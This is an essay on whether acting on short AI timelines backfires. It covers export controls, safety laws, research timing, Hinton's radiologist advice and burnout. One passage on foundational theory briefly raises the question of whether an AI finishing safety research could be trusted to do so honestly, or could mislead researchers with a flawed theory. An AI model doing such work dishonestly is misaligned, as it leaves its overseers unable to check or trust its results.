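Many of those chips are in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing a report in the South China Morning Post, puts the computing power China rents abroad at about one million H100-equivalents this year, slightly more than Huawei will produce. In November the United States began requiring licences for data centres in five countries if they host advanced chips for Chinese users. The rule should weaken Chinese AI in the short run, but it also gives every company that loses access a new reason to work with Huawei.

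It's uncertain whether Huawei could catch up with Nvidia by 2035. Epoch AI's detailed estimates stop in 2028, but a rough calculation for 2030, using optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, puts Huawei's output at 12–18 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's should be close to 100 million by 2028. If Huawei reached 15 million in 2030, its output would have to grow by about 46% a year to match Nvidia's 2028 output in 2035. If Nvidia's output grew by just 20% a year after 2028, Huawei's would have to grow by almost 90% a year to catch up by 2035. A Chinese EUV machine could make such growth possible, but Epoch AI doesn't expect one until after 2030.

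### What China would have done without controls

The export controls backfire if China ends up in a stronger position than it would have reached without them, even if it never overtakes the United States. Comparing Huawei with Nvidia can't show whether this has happened, because without the controls China might be stronger or weaker than it is today.

The equipment controls should be compared with what would have happened without them, as AI Frontiers tries to do. If SMIC had received its first EUV machine in 2019, it would probably have bought many more, and the government would have funded it. SMIC would now probably be the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC. Western companies would have expected lower profits and invested less. On this account, the controls have left China with far fewer chips, and they would have to backfire badly in the 2030s to outweigh that.

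China also wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 export controls. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a goal of its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015. Huawei first released its software for AI chips in 2018. So the controls made an existing effort more urgent.

The case against the chip ban is stronger, because without it Chinese AI companies would have had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software. Most would have bought from Nvidia, as they did before the ban and still do when they can. Huawei would have had fewer customers and less feedback, and American officials could still have cut off supplies later, when transformative AI was closer. But Chinese AI companies would also have had excellent chips for several more years. The ban limits China's computing power in the short term but hastens its independence from American chips,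 so it benefits the United States on balance only if transformative AI arrives before China becomes independent.

China could be harder to influence even if it has fewer chips. If SMIC had filled its factories with Dutch machines, it would have depended on ASML for parts and repairs, and the Dutch government could have used that dependence in a crisis. If China builds its own machines by 2035, the Dutch government will not have this leverage, and a count of China's chips would not measure the loss.

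Repealing the controls might not undo this, as the H200 decision suggests. When the United States offered to sell the chip, Beijing attached conditions that protected its drive for self-reliance, and it later blocked Nvidia's imports. Delaney argues that people can switch from an urgent plan to a patient one if AI turns out to be late, but this doesn't fully apply here because China has made its own plans in the meantime. Beijing might have favoured Chinese chips anyway, or it might be bargaining for better American ones.

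The evidence so far favours the equipment controls even if AI comes in the early 2030s. The chip ban is more doubtful. It has deprived China of a great deal of computing power, which is valuable if AI arrives within a few years, but it has also given Huawei the partner it lacked. Whether the ban backfires depends mostly on whether China learns to make EUV machines, or to do without them, before transformative AI arrives.

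### Laboratory security and mandatory testing

Rules for AI companies can provoke a domestic backlash. One of the "regretful" actions on Clark's list is a huge increase in security at leading AI labs. Tighter security would make it harder for spies and disloyal employees to steal a model, but it would also make life miserable for the people who work there. Clark fears that if powerful AI took much longer than expected, labs might find the burden too great and move away from extreme security.

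A lab that tightens security and then returns to its old level has wasted money and annoyed its staff, but the policy has backfired only if the lab ends up with less protection than steady improvement would have given it. Clark's list of "no regret" actions also includes investment in securing AI developers, so he is objecting to extreme security measures. He counts slower progress as a drawback, but someone who thinks AI is arriving too fast may see it as a benefit.

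Clark's other example is a requirement that outsiders test models before release. Companies did such testing voluntarily when he wrote in March 2025. A mandate would be valuable if dangerous models were imminent, but it would add cost and delay to every release. If years of tests found nothing alarming, companies would have a good argument for repealing the mandate, possibly just before the tests were needed.

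He saw a preview of this backlash in the fight over SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and assess before releasing it whether it could help cause a catastrophe, such as a mass-casualty attack. From 2026, they would also have had to hire independent auditors each year.

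OpenAI, Google, Meta, many investors and several of California's Democratic members of Congress opposed the bill. Some critics said it was based on hypothetical dangers, and others feared it would discourage companies from releasing models for anyone to download and modify. Wiener dropped plans for a new regulator and narrowed the state's power to sue before harm occurred. The legislature passed the amended bill in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month.

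The fight over SB 1047 shows how strongly companies can resist safety rules, but it doesn't test Clark's prediction, because the bill never took effect and nobody grew tired of complying with it. Newsom vetoed it on the grounds that it focused on the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, not because he thought AI was far away. He said that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

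A year after SB 1047's defeat, Newsom signed another California safety bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but doesn't require independent testing. SB 1047 may have made this milder law possible by starting the argument and showing which parts companies would accept.

The damage may have been greater at the national level. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision 99 to 1. That August, technology investors and executives announced a campaign group with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict regulation. SB 1047 probably helped mobilise them, but companies facing AI bills in dozens of states had enough reason to organise without it.

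### Resilience or restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject many such policies. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will transform society over decades, because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly. They want governments to focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and to be wary of restricting who can build or use powerful AI.

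Their argument against restriction doesn't depend entirely on slow progress. Limiting AI to a few companies concentrates power, and it leaves everyone exposed if one of them makes a mistake or has its model stolen. As training becomes cheaper, more people can build a given kind of model, so governments need increasingly intrusive rules to stop them. When the restrictions eventually fail, society has had little practice coping with what they held back.

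Resilience measures place defences closer to where harm would occur. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and software firms can use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. These measures work whichever country's model an attacker uses, and most are useful even without AI, so they are much less likely than a chip ban to backfire if AI comes late.

The main objection to these defenses is that they may not be ready if AI comes early. Hospitals and power companies take years to replace old software, and vaccine factories take years to build. Sullivan and Feldman make a similar point about safety measures and political support, which need to develop as fast as AI does, and only some futures leave time for that. It is also unclear whether better software or vaccines would help much against a misaligned AI that could outthink the people defending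 against it.

However, restrictions can give society time to become more resilient. Helen Toner has proposed treating the period between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its spread to almost everyone as an "adaptation buffer", which society should use to prepare. A chip ban that delays China by two years helps more if American hospitals fix their software in that time, and helps very little if nobody prepares.

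Resilience policies can also go wrong if AI comes early. Narayanan and Kapoor favour the open release of models, partly because it gives defenders access to them and prevents a few companies from controlling the technology. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Someone who supports open release because they expect slow progress could regret it if progress is fast, as much as others might regret the chip ban if AI comes late.

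The case for resilience doesn't require long timelines, though. Sullivan and Feldman put resilience ahead of containment in the scenario where superintelligence is possible, catching up is easy and China is racing, because other countries will soon have whatever the United States builds. If the controls do help China develop its own chips, that scenario becomes more likely, and the United States will need defences it could have started building earlier.

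## Neglected long-term research and training

People who think AI is three years away can easily put off work that takes ten, such as founding a research field or training the people who will run it. If AI then comes late, people will want the results, and some of the work can't be rushed. Most of this loss is opportunity cost. Acting on short timelines backfires in the strict sense when people who expect AI soon talk others out of training, because a profession can then end up smaller than if they had said nothing.

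### The chance of finishing in time

A project's lead time is the time between starting it and its having its effect. The simplest assumption is that a project achieves nothing if transformative AI arrives first. Its expected value is then

*V* × *P*(*T* > *ℓ*),

where *V* is its value if it is finished in time, *ℓ* is its lead time and *T* is the time until transformative AI arrives.

In his Forethought essay, Ord applies this to writing a book. After *The Precipice*, his book about existential risks, he thought there was no time for another, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. He allows about five years to plan a book, find a publisher, write it and wait for it to influence people. Since he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, the book would keep 80% of the value it would otherwise have. It would keep half for someone who puts the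 chance at 50%.

A project that loses half its value may still be worth doing if it is better than the alternatives, such as a quick project that is almost certain to be finished in time.

| Chance that AI arrives before the book has its effect | Share of the book's value that remains | How much more valuable than the quick project the book must be |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 50% | 2 times |
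| 80% | 20% | 5 times |

Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best about half the time once they take AI timelines into account. His guess allows for AI safety being more neglected now than it will be later, which sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing late. But it also depends on his own timelines. Someone whose probability of short timelines has risen from 20% to 50% should expect fewer slow projects to remain their best option, though a very good one still would.

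The calculation treats every project as all or nothing, but few are. A doctoral student publishes papers along the way, and so loses less than the formula implies if AI arrives in the fourth year. A new institute may open after five years and do most of its good over the following ten, so it loses more. Ord's median is 2038, about 12 years after he wrote, so on his view anything that needs 12 years to produce results keeps only half its expected value.

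### Growth and work that can't be hurried

The calculation also treats *V* as fixed, but some projects become much more valuable over time because they grow. In 2009 Ord and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to help the world's poorest. More than 10,000 people have joined since, and Ord thinks they have done thousands of times as much good as he could have alone. He also recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance and Ord didn't know what the term meant. Hundreds of people now work in it. Both examples are successes, but many new organisations and fields never grow like this.

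A pause in recruitment can leave a growing field much smaller years later. If a field has 100 people and grows by 20% a year, it will have about 890 after 12 years. If its members spend the first two years entirely on urgent work and train nobody, it will have about 620. The difference of 270 people is nearly three times the field's original size. The difference would be much smaller if the field was going to stop growing at 600 anyway.

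In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord considered what to do early and what to leave until later. He first gave a reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making a particular kind of AI safer may learn that it was the wrong kind, that other people would have solved the problem anyway, or that later tools would have made the work easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done decades ahead was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

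Other kinds of work gain from an early start. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, it is better to find out early. A degree is worth more to someone who has a whole career to use it. An hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of other people's work later, though Ord warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. Some research also has many steps that must happen in order. Ord was least sure about this last reason, because the examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

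The paper therefore supports only some of the work that people with short timelines neglect. It favours training people and building institutions early but counts against detailed early research on AI systems that nobody has built. Ord allowed for exceptions, such as early research that shows whether a risk is credible or wins a new field some academic respect. He later added his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt's version of the neglectedness premise, under which some early research is a good hedge against danger that comes sooner than expected.

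The balance between growing the community and working on the problem directly has also shifted since 2014. Ord was relying on a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. A community growing 20% a year becomes a hundred times larger in about 25 years. Over the 12 years between Ord's recent essay and his 2038 median, it would grow ninefold. That is still a large return, but it is no longer far greater than the return on direct work.

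### How quickly to spend

Funders face the same choice with money, which they can spend on AI safety now or invest and spend later. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model of a single funder with $4 billion. Each year the funder can save, buy research or buy influence over how companies develop AI. Savings grow by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% later. The aim is to maximise

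*U* = ∫ *p*(*t*) × *Q*(*t*) × exp(−*kt*) d*t*,

where *p*(*t*) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time *t*, *Q*(*t*) is the chance that it goes well if it does, and *k* is a discount of 2% a year, mainly for other catastrophes that could make the work pointless.

*Q* rises along an S-shaped curve as the funder builds up research and influence. Early efforts hardly improve the odds, later ones improve them quickly, and eventually there is little left to gain. Spending also has sharply diminishing returns within a single year. Doubling a year's research budget produces only about 23% more research, so a funder who saves everything for a final rush gets poor value.

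The influence and research a funder has already bought lose value at very different rates. Influence over companies loses half its value in about 2.8 years, because other companies may overtake them. Research loses about 3% of its value a year, so it takes about 23 years to lose half. Cook thought that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 might still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050.

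The table gives the approximate share of its capital that the funder should spend each year until 2030, depending on how hard it is to make AGI go well and on AGI's median arrival date.

| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Shorter timelines call for faster spending, but every figure in the table is higher than the rate at which Cook and Corlouer thought funders were spending, which was at most 3% a year. Even a funder who expected AGI in 2050 had reason to speed up, partly to build the stock of research early. The model counts skilled researchers as part of that stock, so the faster spending could include paying for training. Spending quickly is therefore compatible with taking long timelines seriously, provided that some of the money goes to work with a long lead time.

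Choosing the right pace of spending matters more if AGI comes early. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best schedule improves the outcome by 12–39% when the median AGI date is 2030 and by 2–12% when it is 2050. Cook and Corlouer also found that a funder who expects AGI soon should rarely save for the possibility that it comes late. The exceptions are mostly cases where success is unlikely now but would become much more likely after a few decades of preparation.

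These results depend on about 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent as little as five minutes on some of them. The advice also changes with the funder's budget, because a poorer funder does better to save until it can afford enough to reach the steep part of the curve. Cook estimated that effective altruists had $32.3 billion available. Of this, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt less than three weeks after the model came out.

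The model also assumes that spending has no effect on when AGI arrives, and it deals poorly with research that other people pay for. Cook and Corlouer think the second problem is its biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. If universities and governments will do most of the work by 2045, a funder's choices today matter much less. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents a rival model, which it acknowledges is wrong, that never recommends spending more than 5% a year, even when AGI is expected soon. Together, the two models give some reason to spend faster if AGI is close, but no reliable figure for how much faster.

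### Research that AI might finish

New fields, foundational theory and AI safety work in China suffer most from a focus on the next few years. Taylor and MacAskill argue in their Forethought note that a strong community of safety researchers in China would take a long time to develop, and that it would matter more if AI comes late, when Chinese companies are more likely to be in the lead. They make the same argument for supporting politicians running for junior offices, since a state legislator takes years to reach a powerful position. Professional relationships also take years to build, and spending more later can't make up for the lost time.

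Foundational theory, such as agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions, is a less clear case. Researchers in this field don't expect practical results for many years, so the lead-time calculation counts against it. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that the calculation overlooks the possibility of AI systems continuing unfinished work if they become capable researchers. People could use a half-developed theory to direct those systems, and without it they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which research is worth doing.

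This changes the formula. If AI arrives before the research is finished, the work keeps some share *s* of its value, and its expected value becomes

*V* × [*P*(*T* > *ℓ*) + *s* × *P*(*T* ≤ *ℓ*)].

Charbel-Raphaël, a commenter who disagreed with Nesov, guessed that short timelines make such research a tenth as useful, which puts *s* at about 0.1. The next table compares his guess with a more generous one.

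| Chance that AI arrives first | Value left if *s* = 0 | If *s* = 0.1 | If *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 75% |
| 80% | 20% | 28% | 60% |

Nesov's argument therefore matters most for people who are nearly sure that AI will come early, because they would otherwise dismiss long-term research almost completely. At Charbel-Raphaël's figure, it makes little difference to anyone else.

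The argument has become more plausible since April 2025, because much foundational theory is mathematical and AI has since solved important open problems in mathematics, as Todd reported in October 2026. But mathematicians had already stated most of those problems precisely, whereas much of the work in agent foundations is finding out what the precise problem is. If AI remains better at solving problems than at choosing them, human researchers can contribute most in the early, confused stage of a theory, before AI takes over. If AI becomes good at both, the researchers' notes may save it very little time.

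Somebody also has to direct the AI to do the work. Nikola Jurkovic replied to Nesov that company leaders will decide what their AI researchers study and may neglect theories they don't respect. He concluded that researchers with long-term agendas should put more effort into making their case and postpone projects that need a lot of engineering, which AI will make much easier. John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, answered that no company stays far ahead for long and that outside researchers can use the public models. That was true in 2025, but other commenters replied that companies might keep their best systems for themselves once those systems could speed up AI research, and that even a 90-day lead could then be enormous.

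The objection about trust is harder to answer. Foundational theory is supposed to help people make AI safe, so asking an AI to complete it assumes that the AI can already be trusted to do so honestly, or that people can check the result. Computers can check a proof, but not whether its definitions capture what people meant by a safe goal. A flawed theory might even lead many AI researchers in the wrong direction, as Charbel-Raphaël warned.

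None of this helps much with relationships in China or with training. Although an AI can continue a half-finished theory from a document, it can't complete a person's medical degree for them.

### Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists

The best-known advice to abandon training because of AI came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI systems. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He called it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in Fortune. The New Republic quotes a longer version, in which Hinton added that "we’ve got plenty of radiologists already".

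The advice made sense if the forecast was right. An American who entered medical school in 2016 would spend four years there, usually a year in general training and then four years learning radiology, and would qualify in about 2025. If AI took over in 2021, that student would never practise independently, and on Hinton's later date they would do so for only about a year.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, distinguishes Hinton's forecast from his advice. Hinton was an expert on whether AI could read medical images, but whether to stop training radiologists also depended on questions outside his field: what else radiologists do, how many scans doctors would order, and how quickly hospitals would adopt the technology.

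Those other questions mattered a great deal. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that by 2025 many AI models beat radiologists on standard tests, but some did much worse on scans from hospitals whose data they hadn't been trained on. Regulators held systems that work without a doctor to a stricter standard, and insurers were reluctant to cover them. A study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Reading scans faster has also increased demand before. When American hospitals replaced film with digital images in the 2000s, each radiologist could read more scans, and doctors ordered many more.

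Some students did take the warnings seriously. For *Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Canadian Medical Students' Preference for Radiology Specialty* (2019), Gong, Nugent and colleagues surveyed students at all 17 Canadian medical schools in March 2018. Of the 322 who answered, 29% thought AI would replace radiologists in the foreseeable future, but 68% thought it would reduce demand for them. One-sixth of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said they would not consider it because of anxiety about AI.

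One-sixth would be a large loss for a profession, but in this survey it was only about a dozen people. The students chose whether to respond, and their reported intentions may have changed before they applied. Their worries could also have come from many sources besides Hinton. A second survey, of 401 Canadian students and residents, suggests that the worry has lasted. According to a summary by RT Medical, a medical technology company, a third of those interested in radiology said that AI discouraged them, while 13% found it encouraging.

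A fall in interest leads to a shortage only if training places go unfilled. American hospitals fill theirs through the Match, an annual system that pairs medical graduates with training programmes. Radiology applications were low around the time of Hinton's remark, but they had fallen before he made it. Total applicants fell from 1,543 in 2009 to 1,141 in 2015, when about one in seven places went unfilled (Shi, 2015, *May the Match Be Ever In Your Favor*). Shi, a new radiology resident, blamed most of the fall on a poor job market after the recession, although fellow students were already telling her that machines would take over.

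Interest then recovered just when Hinton's advice should have reduced it. Futela, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates* (2026), found that competition for places increased sharply between 2016 and 2018. People who were still in college when Hinton spoke would have applied several years later, but their numbers show no sign of a collapse either. From 2020 to 2025 the number of applicants rose by 9% and the number of places by 11%.

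*Match Day 2026* (Radiology Business, 2026) reports that radiology did have fewer applicants in the 2026 Match, even though programmes offered a record 1,478 places. Data from APDR, the association of radiology programme directors, show that American applicants still well outnumbered places. Applications across all specialties had also fallen by 6%, so worry about AI explains at most part of the decline.

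The United States has too few radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that their number grew by 12% between 2010 and 2022, barely keeping up with the population. Meanwhile, older patients needed more scans. RSNA's *As the Radiologist Shortage Continues, The Specialty Copes and Hopes for Change* attributes the shortage to early retirement, rising demand and limited federal funding for training places, and reports record student interest. AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. radiologist staffing lags EU peers, RCR census shows* reports that Britain also has a shortage and that its Royal College of Radiologists wants more training places. If the number of places is the limit, a student who chooses surgery over radiology mostly makes room for another applicant.

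Hinton's advice therefore probably changed some careers but didn't cause the shortage. The people who ran training programmes ignored it. If American hospitals had stopped taking new trainees in 2017, they would by now be missing about five graduating classes of at least 1,000 radiologists each, or roughly an eighth of the 38,000 practising in 2022. Reopening the programmes today would produce no new radiologists until about 2031, and many of the former teachers would have left. Acting on the forecast would then have backfired in the strict sense, because patients would have waited longer for diagnoses.

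The case is weaker evidence about transformative AI than about narrow tools, because a system that could do everything a radiologist does, including talking to patients and supervising scans, would remove most of the obstacles that saved the profession. But it still shows the risk of turning a forecast about one ability directly into advice about a whole career.

### Students and teachers in AI safety

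AI safety has fewer protections than radiology against the same mistake. When radiologists became scarce, their pay rose, which gave students a strong reason to apply. *Works in Progress* puts their average income in 2025 at $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. No employer will pay a student today for the expertise in Chinese AI policy that the world may need in 2038. Public bodies also count radiology trainees each year and notice when there are too few. AI safety is a young field that relies on a few funders and mentors, so a shortage of specialists might go unnoticed until employers tried to hire them.

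There is little systematic evidence on how many students have left university because they expect advanced AI soon, or on how many of them would otherwise have gone into AI safety after graduating. A count of departures would reveal little about the harm, because a student who takes a year off to join a safety organisation and then returns has lost little and may choose a better thesis topic as a result. It would be more useful to compare what the students who left were doing five years later with what similar students who stayed were doing.

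People early in their careers have the most to lose by cutting their training short if timelines prove long. Delaney lists career capital, meaning the skills, credentials and contacts that make a person more effective later, among the reasons to plan for longer timelines. Many people in AI safety are early in their careers and would have much more influence in ten years. Someone who leaves a degree at 20 gives up more of that future influence than someone who postpones a sabbatical at 50, and also has less to offer an urgent project now.

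Outreach to students is vulnerable for a similar reason. Taylor and MacAskill think that contact with high-school and college students is worth much less if AI research is fully automated in 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045. A funder convinced of the early date could reasonably close such a programme. But a programme that brings in people who later recruit and teach others is one of the few things a field can't buy in its final year. Delaney argues that people can switch to long-term plans if AI turns out to be late, but he makes an exception for community building because it takes a series of steps that can't be rushed at the end.

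Urgent work can also train people, as Taylor and MacAskill's point about research communities implies. This is a strong reply because people keep their skills after their papers stop being relevant. Someone who spends two years testing a model that becomes obsolete still learns how to design an experiment and how to tell a real effect from a mistake. For many technical jobs, that may be better preparation than a doctorate on a topic that AI progress overtakes.

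Learning on the job works less well for skills that urgent projects don't use. Testing an American company's latest model doesn't teach people Mandarin or build trust with Chinese officials, and a field that hires only for the next two years will train few theorists. It also depends on having someone to learn from, and experienced people may be too busy, as in radiology. Carolyn Meltzer, a radiologist and medical school dean, told RSNA that shortages leave academic staff less time for research, which holds back the whole field.

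The same could happen in AI safety if its senior researchers, who are best placed to help if AI comes early, spend all their time on the next model. Junior researchers would gain experience but get little guidance, and fewer people would be able to run a project in 2035. A senior researcher who supervises two junior colleagues on an urgent project works somewhat more slowly, but if AI comes late, those colleagues can supervise others.

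## Burnout and personal sacrifice

People who expect transformative AI within a few years sometimes live as if in an emergency. They work through weekends, stop paying into a pension or put off having children. If transformative AI arrives later than they expected, they may have lived this way for ten or twenty years when they had planned for three.

The harm from burnout and personal sacrifice falls mainly on the people who choose to accept it. This harm counts against betting on short timelines, but it is tiny compared with the stakes in the leverage argument. It matters more to that argument if it also leaves the field with fewer capable people, or worse judgement, when AI finally arrives.

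### An emergency with no end date

The World Health Organization's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) defines burnout as a syndrome that results from chronic workplace stress. It has three parts: people feel exhausted, they become distant from their job or cynical about it, and they work less effectively. The WHO doesn't classify it as a medical condition.

*Understanding the burnout experience* (Maslach and Leiter, 2016) links burnout to constant overload, which leaves people little chance to recover. Burnout is also more common where people have little control over their work or get little reward for it. People can rest after an ordinary crisis, but a crisis with no end date leaves them no time to recover. People working on AI safety can also lack control and reward. Most of them can't affect how fast companies build AI, and if a disaster doesn't happen, it will be hard to tell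 whose work prevented it.

In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine, a long-standing member of the LessWrong community, compares a house on free with one that is sinking into quicksand over decades. It makes sense to alarm everyone in the burning house, because they need to act at once. The sinking house is just as deadly, but nobody can stay in fight or flight for decades. Unless there is a quick way out, frightening people leaves them exhausted and in the same danger. Valentine also thinks people burn out when a problem seems desperate and nothing they do appears to help.

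He likens talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, an audio illusion in which the pitch seems to rise forever. Changing forecasts can have a similar effect. Anyone pacing themselves by Kokotajlo's median after *AI 2027* came out would have seen the predicted date move later by more than the time that had passed, and then jump earlier again.

The link between stress at work and burnout is weaker than this account suggests. *Beliefs about burnout* (Bianchi and Schonfeld, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 48 studies that followed 26,319 people over time. Job stressors such as workload had only small effects on burnout, and there was better evidence that burnout predicts later stress at work than the reverse. Personality, illness and events outside work may matter more. But these findings may not apply to people who expect advanced AI soon, because most jobs don't involve believing that everyone might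 die, and that belief affects people outside work too.

### What long hours achieve

The best-known data on very long working weeks come from British munitions factories in the First World War. Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, reanalysed 122 weekly records of hours and output for four groups of workers, about 210 people in all. Most munitions workers were paid by the piece, so the factories counted output carefully.

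Below 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Above that, each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. Workers produced little more in 70 hours than in 56. Workers who lost their Sunday off produced about 10% less, even when total hours stayed the same. Pencavel estimates that 48 hours of work spread over six days produced slightly more than 70 hours spread over seven.

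The data probably understate the damage, because people too ill to work dropped out of the figures and patriotism may have kept tired workers going. Tiredness can also carry over from one week to the next, as Pencavel (2016) argues in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*.

These findings are harder to apply to AI researchers, whose work is less repetitive than making shell parts. A researcher may solve a problem on a walk, or waste a month on a bad idea they would have spotted after a holiday. In the comments on Valentine's essay, one person argued that working 70 hours a week backfires after about 12 weeks. Another, who had kept up similar hours for much longer, wasn't convinced. The munitions data are a good reason to take a day off each week, but they don't show that a 55-hour week is a mistake.

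Long hours may also damage health. *Global, regional, and national burdens of ischemic heart disease and stroke* (Pega, Náfrádi and colleagues, 2021) presents the first joint estimates of this harm by the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization. It combines labour surveys from 154 countries with reviews of studies comparing people who worked at least 55 hours a week with people who worked 35 to 40. Those who worked the longer hours had a 17% higher risk of dying from heart disease and a 35% higher risk of stroke. The paper estimates that long hours caused about 745,000 deaths in 2016, among 488 million people who worked them.

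The studies behind these estimates were observational, and people who work 55 hours a week may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Pega and colleagues judged the evidence too weak to estimate any harm from working 41 to 54 hours. Most of the deaths were among people aged 60 to 79 who had worked long hours between the ages of 45 and 74, according to CNN's *Long working hours kill hundreds of thousands of people a year*. The findings are therefore of little concern for a 28-year-old who works 60 hours a week until 2029, but of more concern for someone who keeps up those hours for 30 years because AI always seems to be three years away.

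### Strain among people who work on AI

Reports of extreme hours at AI companies are common. *Some Silicon Valley AI startups are asking employees to adopt China’s outlawed ‘996’ work model* (Nolan, 2025) described firms that expect 12-hour days, six days a week. PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams* cites an October 2025 Wall Street Journal report of 80- to 100-hour weeks at the big AI companies. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) adds some harder evidence, a jump that year in corporate card spending on weekend takeaways in San Francisco.

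The pressure hadn't eased by August 2026. Workers at leading companies described working up to 90 hours a week in Allwork.Space's *AI Promised A Four-Day Workweek. Tech Workers Say They’re Working 90-Hour Weeks* (2026). TechSpot reported that a former OpenAI employee had told the BBC about regular "crisis meetings", weekend work and harsh performance reviews. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC.

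These accounts come mostly from people with something striking to report, and they contain little about safety staff in particular. Competition, money or the fear of losing a job can each lead someone to work 90-hour weeks, even if they have no view on when transformative AI will arrive.

Spencer Greenberg's team recently surveyed people who work on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes. He described the results in a 2026 podcast by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, and most were aged 25 to 45.

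| Reported experience | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Some experience of burnout | 59% |
| Psychological challenges at least moderately reduce their effectiveness | 52% |
| Have considered cutting back or leaving because of them | 45% |

Few respondents appeared to have clinical depression or an anxiety disorder. Therapists who treat people in these fields told the podcast's host, Luisa Rodriguez, about something milder and more persistent, which she summed up as a "chronic, low-grade emergency state". Their clients compulsively check the news and feel unable to slow down.

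The survey is weak evidence that short timelines cause the strain. People under strain may have been more likely to answer, and some respondents work on factory farming, which has no AI deadline. The burnout figure is especially hard to interpret. Bianchi and Schonfeld cite a study of nearly 7,000 trainee surgeons in which the burnout rate ranged from 3% to 91%, depending on the definition. Strain is also common in other demanding careers. In a Nature survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns.

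First-hand accounts suggest that working on AI safety makes it harder to rest. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes a fair amount of burnout at Constellation, a workplace shared by many AI safety organisations, where its author spent the summer of 2026. A senior programme manager suggested that people burn out even without working the longest hours, because the moral stakes always give them another reason to keep working. Many also live and socialise with colleagues, so they talk about AI at dinner too.

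Not everyone's effort depends on their timelines. One commenter on Valentine's essay, who works 50 to 70 hours a week, expected to work about as hard if AI were 15 years further away. Longer timelines wouldn't reduce overwork for people like that, because short timelines didn't cause it.

### Pensions, degrees and children

Tired people can usually rest, but some personal choices are harder to reverse. Valentine has heard people say there is no point in saving for retirement because they won't live that long, and ask whether it is ethical to have children who may never grow up. There seem to be no figures on how many people act on these thoughts.

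The cost of not saving is easy to calculate. Suppose a 25-year-old would normally put $6,000 a year into a pension, but saves nothing for ten years because she expects AI to make it pointless. If her investments would have earned a return *r* above inflation, the missing contributions would have been worth

$6,000 × [(1 + *r*)¹⁰ − 1] / *r* × (1 + *r*)³⁰

at age 65. The bracketed part and the division by *r* add up ten yearly payments with their growth, and the last factor covers the 30 years after she turns 35.

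| Return above inflation | Lost by age 65, in today's money | Share of the pension she would have had | Extra yearly saving from age 35 to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $167,000 | 37% | $3,500 |
| 5% | $326,000 | 45% | $4,900 |

At a 5% return, not saving for ten years cost her almost half her pension, because the earliest contributions have the longest time to grow. In exchange, she had $60,000 to spend during those years. The expected value of the lost pension money would be less than $60,000 only if she were more than 80% sure that the money would be useless to her at 65. She could be less sure than that and still prefer to spend it if she values money now more than money in old age.

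Savings may still be useful if AI arrives early. If people survive but can no longer earn a wage, those with investments may be much better off than those without. The case for not saving therefore depends on expecting either catastrophe or such abundance that nobody needs money, and short timelines alone imply neither.

A degree is easier to recover, because many students can take a leave of absence and return. The Constellation author also knows people who ran a university AI safety group full-time while doing just enough work to stay enrolled. Leaving for good is a bigger sacrifice, especially for someone who needs the qualification to practise a profession.

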